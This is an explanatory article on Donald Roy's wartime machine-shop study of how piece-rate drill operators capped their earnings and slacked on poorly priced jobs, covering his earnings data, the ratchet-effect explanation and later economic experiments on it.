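# Donald Roy's machine-shop study: how piece-rate workers held back output

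## What did Donald Roy study, and what pattern did he find?

Donald Roy (1911–1980) was an American sociologist who worked as a drill operator in a factory near Chicago in 1944 and 1945. He kept a daily record of how he and the men around him responded to piecework, a system that pays a worker for each piece he makes. He found that they held back output on both well-paid and poorly paid jobs. They limited their earnings to about $1.25 an hour on jobs with a generous price per piece, even where they could have earned much more. On jobs with a poor price, they hardly tried and accepted the 85 cents an hour that the factory guaranteed. The study is a classic of the sociology of work, and it may interest people who study AI incentives because it records in detail how capable workers behave when their reward depends on a count of their output.

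Roy published these findings in the 1952 article "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop" ("goldbricking" is army slang for shirking). Josée Tertrais-Delpierre translated it into French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (2000). In the abstract, Roy describes the work group as "restricting production day in and day out". Most of the numbers behind that claim describe Roy himself, so how he collected them matters.

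Roy took the drilling job to earn a living, not to study it. He had come to the University of Chicago in 1941 to work towards a doctorate, and he supported his family with whatever work he could find, including spells in a restaurant, a steelworks and a shipyard. Jean-Michel Chapoulie, who wrote the introduction to Roy's collected articles, *Un sociologue à l'usine* (2006), reports that the drilling job was just one that came up. Roy started taking notes about a month later, after his thesis supervisor, the Chicago sociologist Everett Hughes, had introduced him to participant observation, in which a researcher lives or works among the people he is studying. Roy took to the method at once, having done something similar for his master's thesis on a Seattle shanty town, when he registered as homeless and moved into a makeshift dwelling there.

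Roy stayed at the factory for eleven months and kept a diary for ten of them. At the end of each day he wrote down from memory what he had thought, seen and heard, and he only occasionally risked taking discreet notes at the machine. He recorded his own output openly, but told neither the managers nor his fellow workers that he was doing research. Roy thought being part of the group was a great advantage, because workers who restrict output are wary of observers. It also led him to join the operators' ongoing fight with management, half-heartedly at first and later with conviction. His taking sides is more of a concern for his account of people's motives than for his count of pieces, though he also decided how many pieces to make.

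### The factory in wartime

Roy called the company "Geer", but Chapoulie thinks, from several clues, that it was the Buda company. The company began making railway equipment in 1881 and later moved into engines. With the war, its workforce grew from about 750 in 1939 to 4,000 in 1944, and the value of its production rose from $3.5 million to $45.6 million. Roy's machine shop had a little over a hundred workers. He ran a radial drill, a large machine whose drilling head moves along a swinging arm to reach any point on a heavy part. He worked from three in the afternoon until eleven at night, when fewer bosses were around, which probably made both his research and everyone's idling easier.

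Roy wrote little about the war in his articles, and Chapoulie argues that readers should give it more weight than Roy did. By 1942 the United States had full employment, and employers were short of workers. The National War Labor Board, a federal body, arbitrated disputes between unions and employers. Under the wartime compromise, the unions accepted limits on wage increases and promised not to strike. In return, they got firmer recognition, and companies deducted union dues directly from workers' pay.

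Changing jobs was difficult too. A worker who left one company needed a certificate before another could hire him, which in 1944 meant a delay of sixty days. Managers had few replacements and rarely dismissed anyone. Roy noted that one man who wanted the company to fire him only got a transfer to another department. Chapoulie cites a personnel manager who complained in 1946 that the usual punishments had stopped working, because workers welcomed a suspension as a break and a dismissal let them change employers without going through the controls.

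In 1944, an operator who dawdled ran little risk of losing his job, and one who disliked the piece rates could not easily leave for a plant with better ones. Both conditions would tend to encourage holding back, but Roy had no peacetime shop for comparison, so we can't tell from his data how much they contributed.

### How the pay scheme worked

For each job, management timed the work (a "time study") and set a piece rate, or price, for every acceptable piece. The operator "turned in" his finished pieces, and the company credited him with those that passed inspection. Multiply the number of pieces by the price and you get what he "earned", in the shop's sense of the word. This was not necessarily what he was paid. Behind the piece rate stood a base rate, 85 cents an hour in Roy's case, which he received however little he turned in. Taking one hour at a time:

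pay = the larger of (price × pieces) and 85 cents

Suppose that the price is 10 cents a piece.

| Pieces per hour | "Earned" at piece rates | Actual pay | Pay for a little more output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $0.40 | $0.85 | nothing |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.85 | nothing |
| 8.5 | $0.85 | $0.85 | 10 cents per piece |
| 10 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 10 cents per piece |
| 12.5 | $1.25 | $1.25 | 10 cents per piece |

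An operator who makes 6 pieces an hour earns 60 cents at the piece rate but is paid the base rate of 85 cents. If he speeds up to 8 pieces, he produces a third more for the same pay. His piecework earnings reach the base rate at 8.5 pieces, and each further piece adds 10 cents. Going from 6 pieces to 12.5 more than doubles his output but raises his pay by 47%.

The operators called it "making out" when their piecework earnings at least reached the base rate. A "gravy job" had a price that made good earnings easy, and a "stinker" had one that seemed to put them out of reach. The label depended on the price as well as the work, so the same piece of drilling could be gravy at 15 cents and a stinker at 6.

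Between 9 November 1944 and 30 August 1945, Roy worked 1,850.5 hours, of which 1,350.9, or 73%, were on piecework production. He spent most of the other hours on new jobs that had no piece rate yet, on setting up, and on repairing defective parts. The distribution that follows covers only the piecework hours.

### Two peaks

Roy sorted those 1,350.9 hours by his hourly earnings, which ranged from 9 cents to $1.66. He also split the hours into two periods, before and after the beginning of March.

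| Hourly earnings (cents) | Hours, whole period | Share of whole period (%) | Share, Nov–Feb (%) | Share, Mar–Aug (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown, but under 85 | 103.9 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 4.9 |
| 5–14 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15–24 | 51.0 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 25–34 | 49.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 35–44 | 150.1 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| 45–54 | 144.5 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
| 55–64 | 57.7 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
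| 65–74 | 63.8 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 75–84 | 57.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| **All under 85** | **681.5** | **50.4** | **71.7** | **34.4** |
| 85–94 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 95–104 | 19.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 105–114 | 17.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 115–124 | 83.0 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| 125–134 | 496.3 | 36.7 | 16.1 | 52.3 |
| 135–164 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 165–174 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **All 85 and over** | **669.4** | **49.6** | **28.3** | **65.6** |

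Roy "made out", or earned at least the base rate, in 49.6% of his piecework hours, so the base rate was almost exactly his median hourly earnings. If he had worked at a steady effort on jobs of varying difficulty, you would expect most of his hours to fall near that rate, with fewer far above or below it. But he earned between 95 cents and $1.14 an hour in only 37.4 hours over ten months.

Roy earned between $1.25 and $1.34 an hour in 74.1% of the hours in which he made out, and between $1.25 and $1.29 in 64.1% of them. Only an hour and a half of his work paid more than $1.34 an hour. The lower peak is broader. Of the hours below the base rate, 43.2% fell between 35 and 54 cents, or 51% if one leaves out the hours for which he had no exact figure.

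Comparisons with other workers make it plausible that Roy's average output was ordinary for the shop. He often noted the daily output of the day-shift man who ran the same drill, and it roughly matched his own. Among the men on his own shift who did similar work, he judged four to be more skilled than he was and seven less skilled, though only three of those seven stayed long enough to really belong to the group. He also overheard a turret-lathe operator complain that a man could reach the base rate only half the time, and the others agreed. Roy's own figure was 49.6%. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the shape of the distribution, since he tabulated nobody else's hours in the same way. We mostly have to trust his diary for his statement that two peaks were the rule throughout the shop.

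### Why not learning, or easy and hard jobs?

Both peaks appear in both the early and the later months, so they are not simply the result of Roy starting out slow, having never worked in a machine shop, and then becoming fast. He first reached $1.25 an hour on 13 November, four days into the record. From March to August, when he was a much better driller, he still spent more than a third of his piecework hours below the base rate.

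As Roy learned the work, the share of hours in which he made out rose from 28.3% to 65.6%, and the lower peak moved up one band, from 35–44 cents to 45–54. The upper peak did not move. I would expect a worker who was simply getting faster to pass $1.34 at some point during the spring and summer, but Roy practically never turned in that much.

The other explanation is that the jobs came in two kinds, easy and hard. Roy granted that an outsider might think so, and that nobody could set prices that made every job equally rewarding. But errors in pricing ought to scatter, with many jobs priced about right and fewer priced very loosely or very tightly. He thought anyone who knew machine shops would find it hard to believe that the time-study men were able, or even wanted, to set prices in two separate clumps. This argument rests on his knowledge of the trade, because he had no measure of a job's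 difficulty that was independent of how hard somebody worked at it. I think the sharp upper edge of the distribution is better evidence than anything about time-study men. Even if the prices had come in two clumps, the easy jobs should have produced a spread of high earnings, but earnings stopped abruptly at $1.34.

Roy's explanation was that the operators themselves sorted the jobs into good and bad. He imagined two jobs, A and B, with A slightly harder, so that an operator putting the same effort into both would earn 5 cents an hour less on A. When the operator discovers that he can make $1.00 an hour on B, he works harder and gets to $1.25. When he discovers that A will bring only 95 cents, he loses interest and drops to about 50 cents' worth of work an hour. The 5-cent difference has become 75 cents, and from then on he treats B as a "gravy job" and A as a "stinker", along with jobs that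 really are much worse.

The pay formula explains why an operator slowed down on a poorly paid job. If he dropped from 95 cents' worth of work an hour to 50, his output fell by nearly half but his pay fell by only 10 cents, because the base rate guaranteed him 85. The formula doesn't explain why he stopped at $1.25 on the good job, since at 10 cents a piece, making 15 pieces an hour instead of 12.5 would have earned him another 25 cents, and the scheme had no official ceiling. The operators said they stopped because management would cut the price of any job on which they turned in more.

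## How did the operators hold back, and how much output was lost?

The operators held back in four ways, and they meant only one of them to prevent a rate cut. This was quota restriction, in which they stopped at about $1.25 an hour on gravy jobs. They made little effort on stinkers, which is mainly what Roy means by goldbricking. On a few large jobs, they worked slowly on purpose to push management into raising the price. On new jobs with no price yet, they worked slowly so that the time-study man would set a generous one. Roy also counts these last two as goldbricking.

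All four looked alike to an observer. Roy once saw the man at the next drill idling and asked if he had made out already, but learned that he was on a time study. Roy also misjudged his own position. He spent one shift dawdling over 60 pedestals, and "earned" less than $3.00, because he believed they had no price. He found out the next day that management had already set one.

### Stopping at the quota

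When the company hired Roy, a personnel clerk told him that drill operators averaged $1.25 an hour on piecework. Roy repeated this to Jack Starkey, a first-rate driller he was watching to learn the job, and Starkey exploded at the word "average". He said $1.25 was the most a man could turn in, even if he could make more, and that most of the time he couldn't get that much. Starkey said that if he turned in $1.50 an hour on the pump bodies he was drilling, the Methods Department would be there the next day to retime the job and halve the price.

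Roy learned the exact limit from his coworkers. On 13 November he turned in $10.01. The next day Joe Mucha, who ran the same drill on the day shift, told him never to go past $10.25. Mucha worked on the same jobs, and so at the same prices, and he kept an eye on Roy's totals. When Roy later turned in $10.50, or $1.31 an hour, Starkey told him in a friendly way that $1.28 or $1.29 was all right but $1.30 was not. The turret-lathe men could go up to $1.35, but their base rate was 90 cents. Roy wrote in a 1953 article that "group pressures were immediately brought to bear on the excess earner" (quoted in Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019, *Back to the Shop Floor*).

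Starkey also told a cautionary tale about two men on different shifts of the same machine who competed to see who could turn in more. They had reached $1.65 an hour when management halved the price, and they were then stuck with the job because nobody else would take it. Starkey said the Methods Department could cut the price of any job, old or new, by making a small change to the setup or the size of the drill. An operator known as Old Pete told Roy that management had once cut one of his prices from $35.00 per hundred pieces to $19.50. He still made $9.50 a day on the job, so a steep cut did not always turn a gravy job into a stinker. Roy had all these stories at second hand.

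An operator could make more pieces than the quota allowed him to turn in, as long as he hid the extra ones. The operators called this reserve a "kitty". On 22 March Roy made 89 pieces, added 40 from his kitty and turned in 129. A kitty let him have an easier shift later, but it did not let him earn more than the quota.

In practice, a man could save up only so many pieces. On 7 April Roy made 43 pieces in four hours, a pace worth more than $2.00 an hour, and with 11 from his kitty he had a full day's quota by seven in the evening. Only 23 pieces remained in the lot, and Mucha might book those before Roy came back on Monday. A new rule also stopped Roy from drawing material for the next job without a work order. So he sat around for the remaining four hours, and none of the bosses seemed to mind.

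Other men had even more idle time. Ed Sokolsky, who worked nights on Starkey's machine, told Roy about a job worth over $3.00 an hour on which he did his ten hours' work in four. Starkey worked days, when the managers were around, so he had to stretch the same sort of work over the full shift. Sokolsky thought that was harder.

### How much the quota cost

Roy estimated the loss in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. One was to count the time he stood idle. From March to August he was idle for 81.9 of the 469.6 hours he spent on quota work, or 1.39 hours in an eight-hour day. His idle time rose from 0.88 hours a day in March to about two hours in July and August, with a dip in May. On 27 June he worked only three and a half hours out of eight. He was getting better at drilling, and under the quota he took nearly all of the improvement as free time.

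Roy's other estimate was of what he could have earned if he had worked at his best pace all day. He tried jobs out at full speed, usually for a short time, and found 20 that could pay more than $1.30 an hour. The one he spent longest on was making pawls, the catches that stop a ratchet from slipping back. In a test he reached $1.96 an hour on them:

- A day's quota is 8 × $1.25 = $10.00.
- At $1.96 an hour, he needs $10.00 ÷ $1.96 = 5.1 hours to earn it.
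- That leaves 2.9 hours, or 36% of the day.

Roy spent 157.9 hours on pawls and, by this calculation, wasted 57.2 of them. At full pace he would have earned $309.48, against $197.38 at the quota. Across all 20 jobs, he estimated that he wasted 286 of 786.5 hours, or 36.4%, and could have averaged $2.01 an hour.

Those 286 hours are a potential loss, calculated for an operator who could always work at Roy's best tested pace and always stopped at $1.25. Roy reached $1.25 or more in only 497.8 of the 786.5 hours during the ten months. For at least 289 hours he earned less than the quota, so the quota was not limiting his output then.

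A test pace is also hard to keep up all day. On a job making supports, Roy reached $2.55 in a test hour but averaged $2.04 an hour over a full eight-hour day. He used the higher figure to calculate that 51% of the time on that job was lost, while the lower figure gives 39%. But Roy thought his estimates were too low overall, because he would have improved with practice and better operators would have beaten his records if they had had a reason to. He accepted that only an experiment could settle the question.

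The idle time probably understates the loss, because Roy was apparently taking it fairly easy even while the drill was running. Between March and August he needed 6.61 hours of actual work to earn his $10.00, or $1.51 an hour, well short of the $2.01 he thought possible.

### Not trying on stinkers

An operator usually ran a new job hard for an hour or so to work out what it would pay, then decided whether to keep up that pace. If somebody had already warned him that the job was a stinker, he might skip the trial, as Roy often did.

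The men thought a job was worth some effort if it paid about $1.00 an hour, 15 cents over the base rate, but they regarded 95 cents as little better than base pay. Mucha said he could have made out on one job but saw no reason to kill himself for the base rate.

Al McCann, who reached the quota more often than anyone, once got a job at 6.5 cents a piece. He asked Roy how many he would have to make to earn $1.20 an hour. When Roy told him 18 or 19, McCann gave up and immediately slowed down. A few minutes later he decided to try it for an hour, and guessed he was making about 95 cents an hour. By the meal break he had averaged $1.00 an hour for two hours and was thinking of trying to make out.

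Even the best operators goldbricked. Roy heard that Starkey averaged 40 cents an hour one day on a job he disliked. Mike Koszyk, whom the shop regarded as an ace, made nine pieces in three hours on another such job. A manager who judged either man by his output on these jobs would have badly underrated him.

Pendleton and colleagues later used "goldbricking" to mean keeping a steady pace once a worker has earned enough and thinks the next target is out of reach. Roy's goldbricker has usually earned no bonus at all and doesn't expect one.

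Roy could not say how much output the shop lost this way. If a man turns in 42.5 cents' worth of work an hour when he could have made 85 cents, he has in effect worked four hours of an eight-hour day. But the 85 cents is usually his own guess, and Roy had seldom pushed hard enough on a bad job to find out what it could pay.

### The fight over the hinge bases

A small, badly paid order that came up once or twice a year was only a nuisance. But a large one that came back every month or two and kept several shifts busy made a real difference to an operator's work, and the men were more likely to fight for a better price on those jobs by running the machine slowly and arguing.

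Roy followed one such dispute for about nine months. It was over the price for drilling hinge bases, which was 23 cents apiece. Starkey drilled them on the day shift, and Sokolsky, Dooley and McCann drilled them in turn at night. In December Sokolsky was taking apart his heavy jig, the device that held the work in position, almost every day and spending hours cleaning it, which annoyed the superintendent. In February he was making two pieces an hour, worth 46 cents. Management retimed the job but didn't change the price. Sokolsky and Starkey asked for 38 cents, and Sokolsky told Roy that they could make three an hour but would stick to two until they got a decent price.

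By March the rule was three an hour or fewer. In May the Methods Department replied that it could not pay more, because the pieces went into jacks that sold for $14. According to McCann, Starkey then threatened to make out on the job by turning in nothing but scrap. Starkey made 28 pieces one day, which McCann thought was too many for a man who wanted a raise. On 14 August the foreman sat down behind McCann for at least an hour, presumably to see what he could really do. McCann worked very slowly, without a break, and did not look at the foreman or speak to him.

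The slowdown cost the men little or nothing in pay. Because they were experienced men on a heavy machine, they had a special base rate of $1.10 an hour. Three pieces at 23 cents came to 69 cents, and the company paid them $1.10 anyway. It also worked. By 16 August management had raised the price to 28 cents and then to 31. (Roy's diary entries put the starting price at 23 cents, although in a later passage he gives it as 25.)

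The men now wanted 35 cents. McCann said a piece took him exactly 16 minutes, which would have brought $1.16 an hour at the new price. But a few weeks later, bored and with no hope of another price increase, he turned the machine's speed up from 95 to 130, willing to risk burning out his tools. They held up, and he turned in 31 pieces, worth $9.60. Soon he was comfortably finishing a day's quota in six hours. He was sorry he hadn't started sooner, and he worried that management might lower the price again.

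Roy put McCann's new pace at 5.33 pieces an hour, worth $1.65. By that standard, a man who made three an hour was wasting three and a half hours of every eight. At the new pace, even the old price of 23 cents would have brought $1.23 an hour. So unless the setup had changed, the men had spent nine months fighting over a job that could have paid almost the full quota from the start. McCann seems to have been honestly wrong about his 16 minutes, because in hiding the job's potential from management he had never found out how fast he could do it.

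McCann had thought he could make $1.16 but made $1.65. Roy inferred that, by the same proportion, a man who says he could make 85 cents could really make about $1.21. This extrapolates from one man on one job, so it is better to treat it as a guess.

### Working slowly before the price was set

Roy spent 300 hours on jobs that were awaiting a time study. The company paid him by the hour for this work, so he lost nothing by going slowly, and a fast day could leave everyone with a low piecework price afterwards. After five months in the shop, he thought he was already taking it easy on these jobs. McCann, who by then set up machines for the others, gave him slower speeds anyway. Gus Schmidt, at the next machine, still thought Roy was going too fast. He explained that slowing down only while the time-study men were watching wouldn't help, because they compared the day's output with the speed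 they saw when they timed the job.

Roy found working slowly surprisingly tiring, because he had to stand waiting for the tools to cut through the metal. He finished the shift with 64 gears. The next day the job now had a price, $7.95 per hundred. Mucha called it a good job and told him not to give management too many. Roy doubted he could make even 100, but he made 150 in seven and a half hours, including 23 in his best hour. The 150 gears were worth $11.93, more than the quota allowed him to turn in for one day.

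How much Roy held back on the first day depends on the basis of comparison. His 64 pieces were 36% below the 100 he had thought was the most he could make with full effort, 60% below the pace he kept up the next day, and 65% below the pace of his best hour. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since he had a whole shift's experience of the job by then. But he ran the machine at the same speeds he had been using when he left the night before, and practice alone is unlikely to have more than doubled his output overnight.

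The men worked slowly even when no price was at stake. Roy spent another 53 hours repairing defective parts, which carried no bonus and no prospect of one. One night the set-up man told him not to hurry, because they were getting through too many parts. When Sokolsky heard that they had done four, he said he wouldn't have done that many.

### Why there is no single figure for the shop

At the end of the article, Roy gives several estimates of productivity, each as a percentage of what was possible. These estimates measure different things.

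| Output as share of potential | Work it refers to | What counts as the potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83% | Roy's quota work, March to August | His usual working pace, with no idle time |
| 75% | Roy's quota work, July and August | The same |
| 64% | The 20 jobs that could beat the quota | His best pace in tests |
| 56% | Four men's goldbricking on the hinge bases | McCann's later pace |
| 35–40% | Roy's one shift on the gears before pricing | His best hour the next day (35%) or his average pace (40%) |

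Averaging these figures would mean little. The 75% covers two of the six months included in the 83%, and the 64% includes much of the same work, measured against a harder standard. The two lowest figures come from one job each, and Roy could calculate them only because somebody later worked faster on the same job. He had no such comparison for most of the work on which he fell below the base rate, which took up half of his piecework hours.

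The factory could not have recovered all of these losses by ending one habit. Roy pointed out that if the men on the hinge bases had stopped goldbricking, they would have reached the quota and stayed there, at about 75%. He also did not count the time that operators lost because of stockroom staff, inspectors and management's own rules, which he thought slowed production considerably.

Popular retellings tend to simplify the study. Martin (2004), in *Our Love-Hate Relationship with Monetary Incentives*, writes that Roy estimated the shop's output at about half its potential, and that the men kept to between 35 and 54 cents on stinkers because they feared dismissal. Roy's article contains neither claim, and he recorded more than a hundred hours of his own below 35 cents. Martin also writes that angry co-workers accosted Roy for reaching $1.50, whereas the article describes a friendly warning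 from Starkey about $1.31.

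## Why did they hold back, and has the explanation stood up?

The operators said they kept to the quota because they feared rate cuts, an explanation that was already old in 1944. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who made time study famous, had put it at the centre of *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). He called slow working "soldiering", and he thought ordinary laziness did less harm than the deliberate slowness that men agreed on among themselves. He blamed employers for the deliberate kind, arguing that a man whose price had been cut two or three times after he worked harder would make sure it didn't happen again. Taylor wanted management to time each job properly, set a fair price and then leave it alone. The managers at Roy's factory did time the jobs, but the men didn't trust them not to cut the prices.

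### Had the workers misunderstood?

Elton Mayo, an Australian-born psychologist at Harvard Business School, had a different explanation. From 1928 he directed the later stages of a study that had begun in 1924 at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, just outside Chicago. His colleagues watched a group of men wiring equipment and found that they, too, limited their output.

In Roy's summary, Mayo argues that managers think in purely economic terms and keep changing the work to suit new techniques. The workers can't follow the reasoning, and the changes stop them from forming the settled customs that held work groups together before the Industrial Revolution. They become frustrated and fall back on a cruder code that is hostile to management, and restricting output is a symptom of that code.

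Roy thought this was wrong about his own shop. Operators at every machine talked about money, and they sounded shrewd and calculating. He suggested that they might be stopping at the quota to protect their economic interests, or at least their immediate ones. A rate cut would mean earning less for the same work or working harder for the same money. He admitted that they didn't always act the way they talked.

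Roy also found a hint that the Hawthorne workers had understood their employer quite well. John Mills, a former telephone research engineer, wrote in 1946 that Western Electric deserved its reputation for never cutting a piece rate. But when a job paid more than the company thought right for that grade of labour, Mills wrote, its engineers redesigned the job and the company set new terms for it. Starkey accused the Methods Department of much the same thing.

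Roy's diary records that the men working on the hinge bases underestimated what their machine could do. This misunderstanding counts against treating them as perfect calculators, but it isn't the kind Mayo had in mind, so it gives his explanation little support.

The operators kept to a quota and talked constantly about rate cuts, but Roy pointed out that this doesn't prove the fear of cuts made them keep to it. Testing that would require changing the conditions of work to remove most of the fear, then seeing whether output rose. Even then he would want to check other explanations, and he left open the possibility that Mayo was partly right. His own behaviour could not settle the question, because he learned the shop's reasons for holding back at the same time as he learned to hold back.

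### What an operator loses by going all out

The men described what economists call the ratchet effect, in which workers hide what they can do because good performance today leads to a harder target tomorrow. The following example is an illustration, not Roy's own calculation. Suppose an operator can earn $2.50 an hour on a job and the quota is $1.25. He would give up 30 cents to spend an hour idle instead of working. Suppose also that one unrestricted day would make management halve the price for good.

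| Eight-hour day | Hours of real work | Pay | Cost of effort | Pay minus effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping to the quota | 4 | $10.00 | $1.20 | $8.80 |
| Going all out, before the cut | 8 | $20.00 | $2.40 | $17.60 |
| Any day after the cut | 8 | $10.00 | $2.40 | $7.60 |

The operator gains $8.80 once by breaking the quota, then loses $1.20 on every later day he works on the job. He therefore earns more by holding back if the job will last at least 8 more days ($8.80 ÷ $1.20 ≈ 7.3).

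If two men share the job on different shifts and one breaks the quota, he alone gets the $8.80, but both lose $1.20 a day. Together they earn more by holding back if the job has at least four days left, because $8.80 ÷ $2.40 is about 3.7. With six days left, the man who breaks the quota ends up $1.60 ahead and his partner $7.20 behind. If each suspects that the other is about to break the quota, each has a reason to do it first. So the group can't leave the quota to each man's judgement, and it made sense for Mucha to watch Roy's totals.

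The example assumes that the cut is certain, immediate and permanent, that a dollar next week is worth as much as a dollar today, and that idling has no drawbacks. If an unrestricted day brought a cut only half the time, the expected loss would be 60 cents a day, and one man would need 15 more days to make restraint worthwhile. Idling also had a drawback, since Roy found slow days tiring.

The same calculation works for a real job, pawls, on which Roy could earn $1.96 an hour. If the price had been halved, he would have earned 98 cents an hour at full effort, so he would have done better to stop trying and take the base rate. The gravy job would have become a stinker. With the same 30-cent cost of effort, restraint would have left him better off if the job had at least three more days to run. He spent almost twenty days on pawls.

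Short jobs are harder to explain this way. Of the 20 jobs on which Roy could have beaten the quota, seven took him less than a day each in the whole ten months. He still almost never turned in more than $1.34 an hour. He also didn't expect to live with a price for years. Chapoulie reports that by 1950 Roy had, by his own count, held 24 jobs in 20 industries. A short job could come back, but his own future earnings seem too small a reason for such consistent restraint. The other men would have had to live with the lower price, and they had made their views clear to him.

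### What happens when someone changes the conditions?

Economic theorists have worked out when holding back is rational. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) describes the usual model, in which a worker knows how productive he can be, while the firm doesn't know and can't commit to a future pay rate. A fast worker would reveal his ability by producing a lot, so he copies the slow ones. Robert Gibbons applied this reasoning to piecework in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* (1987). In his model, only the worker knows how difficult the job is, and no pay scheme can stop him from restricting output if the firm can't commit to future pay.

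Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, extended the argument to new techniques. Workers on piece rates should welcome a faster method, but if the firm will cut the rate once they earn more, they keep the idea to themselves. Carmichael and Macleod showed that this is inevitable in a competitive environment, but that in some less competitive situations a firm can use piece rates and still get its workers' cooperation.

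Cardella and Depew tested the ratchet effect with people doing real but dull work. At Texas Tech University, they paid participants 20 cents for each fundraising letter they put in an envelope and sealed, over two ten-minute periods. Some participants had the same rate throughout. The others knew in advance that their rate might be halved for the second period. In one condition, anyone who sealed more than 29 letters in the first period would get the lower rate. In another, all seven people in a group would get it if four or more of them sealed more than 29. In a third, groups worked under the same rule but had three minutes to talk in private before they started.

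| First period | People | Average output | Made 29 or fewer | Made 28 or 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat of a cut | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Judged individually | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Judged as a group | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Judged as a group, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

Even the fastest participants could earn more by avoiding the rate cut. Someone able to make 54 letters in the first period and 63 in the second would earn $17.10 by working at full speed in both, but $18.40 by stopping at 29 in the first. When the cut depended on the group, people left it to others to hold back, and output was close to normal. When participants could talk, much of the restriction returned, even though partitions hid them from one another and nobody could punish a person who broke an agreement. An agreement should have been easier to keep in Roy's shop, where Mucha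 and Starkey knew his totals.

Cardella and Depew also found that people who had held back were less productive afterwards, probably because they had practised less. McCann's error over the hinge bases may have had a similar cause. But the experiment told people exactly where the limit was and what would happen if they passed it. It shows that a credible threat of a cut is enough to make people restrict output, but not that Roy's operators did so for that reason.

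Competition can change whether workers hold back. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) had participants play workers and firms over two periods. An able worker could choose high or low output in the first period, and the firm could then charge him a higher or lower fee in the second. Many able workers chose low output, but this holding back almost disappeared when the experimenters made firms compete for workers, or workers for firms.

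This seems to contradict Carmichael and Macleod, but the workers in the two cases may be hiding different things. In the experiment, the worker hides his own ability, which he can take to a rival firm if his employer treats him badly. A drill operator mostly hid how fast a particular job could be done, and once the company knew that, it could put anyone on the job at a lower price. Wartime controls also made it hard for him to leave for a rival in 1944. Peacetime competition might therefore have weakened the quota somewhat, though probably not as much as it did in the laboratory.

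A study of tree planters comes closer to the test that Roy wanted. In *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, Bellemare and Shearer (2014) worked with a company that sets its piece rates by the difficulty of the ground. On one piece of land, the company committed to the rate. On a similar one, it started with a trial rate and promised to raise it if the planters' average productivity over a few days was lower than on the first. Productivity was 20% to 40% lower without the commitment, and the drop was smaller when workers had less time left to benefit from a higher rate. These workers were trying to win a rise rather than avoid a cut, so the closest parallel is with Roy's slow shift on the gears before management set a piece rate for the job.

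More recent evidence comes from a large Chilean drinks company that reorganised its sales force. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, estimate that reducing the ratcheting of targets by one standard deviation raised sales by an average of 19%. They describe earlier field evidence on the size of the output loss from ratcheting as mixed.

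Some people don't respond to a ratchet because they don't notice it. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) found that a complicated pay scheme can hide the incentive to hold back, so that people work harder than a fully rational worker would. In a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri, which Cardella and Depew discuss, most participants revealed in the first round how productive they were, though the people setting their quotas seldom took advantage of it. Roy didn't know about the quota until Starkey told him, so new workers may need someone to teach them to hold back.

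### Would a promise have solved it?

If the operator in the example could be sure that management would never cut the price, he would gain $8.80 every day by working at full speed, and the quota would have no economic purpose. The company would pay the same price per piece and get twice as many pieces from the same machine.

Such a promise is hard to make believable because a manager can keep his word about a job's price and then reclassify the job, move the experienced man to different work, or give the job to a new worker at a lower rate. If Starkey was right, a small change of tooling would also let him get around the promise. He would have to specify what counts as the same job.

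Even a believable promise would solve only part of the problem. A man on a stinker would still get the base rate for doing very little. Workers would also have even more reason to work slowly before a time study, because a generous price would be permanent.

Roy ended his article by praising a different approach, that of Joe Scanlon, a former union man whose reorganisations in the steel industry had reportedly produced remarkable results. Under a Scanlon Plan, everyone in the plant receives a bonus when total labour costs fall below an agreed share of the value of production, and joint committees of workers and managers collect ideas for improvements. An operator who discovers that his drill can safely run faster no longer has his own piece rate to protect, and he shares in the gain if he tells people.

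His share may be very small, though. In a shop of a hundred workers who divide the bonus equally, a man who saves the plant a dollar gets a cent of it, so he may leave the effort to others. And if management reduces the agreed share after a good year, all the workers have the same reason to hold back that a single driller had. Roy relied on magazine articles for Scanlon's results and had not seen the plan at work.

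### What money does not explain

The threat of a rate cut explains why a man would stop at the quota, but it explains less well why he cared so much about reaching it. In *Work Satisfaction and Social Reward in Quota Achievement* (1953), Roy described "making out", or reaching the quota, as a game that the operators played against the clock and the time-study men. A man racing to reach the quota was less bored and less tired, and he gained standing among his fellow workers if he succeeded.

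Some of the diary entries in the 1952 article fit this explanation well. Dick Smith told Roy that he liked the kind of job he could throw himself into and enjoy. Once Roy was a better driller and could make out on most of his regular jobs, the pedestals quickly lost their appeal as the best gravy job. When McCann finally sped up on the hinge bases, he earned only 80 cents more than his guaranteed pay on the first day. He told Roy that going round in circles all evening had been driving him mad. The money and the free time mattered too, but a man who cared only about pay and effort would not have complained about getting his guaranteed $8.80 for an easy shift.

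The operators also made an effort to produce more. In *Efficiency and the Fix* (1954), Roy described how they and the service staff, such as toolroom attendants and stockmen, quietly got round management's rules so that the drillers could get their tools and materials in time to make out. Managers had introduced many of these rules to improve efficiency.

These alliances were not always stable. Chapoulie reports that in another article, never published, Roy described relations between the operators and the inspectors as swinging between open hostility and something like harmony. Even the operators and the set-up men, who were usually allies, sometimes fell out. So the workers were not a united group whose only aim was to keep production down.

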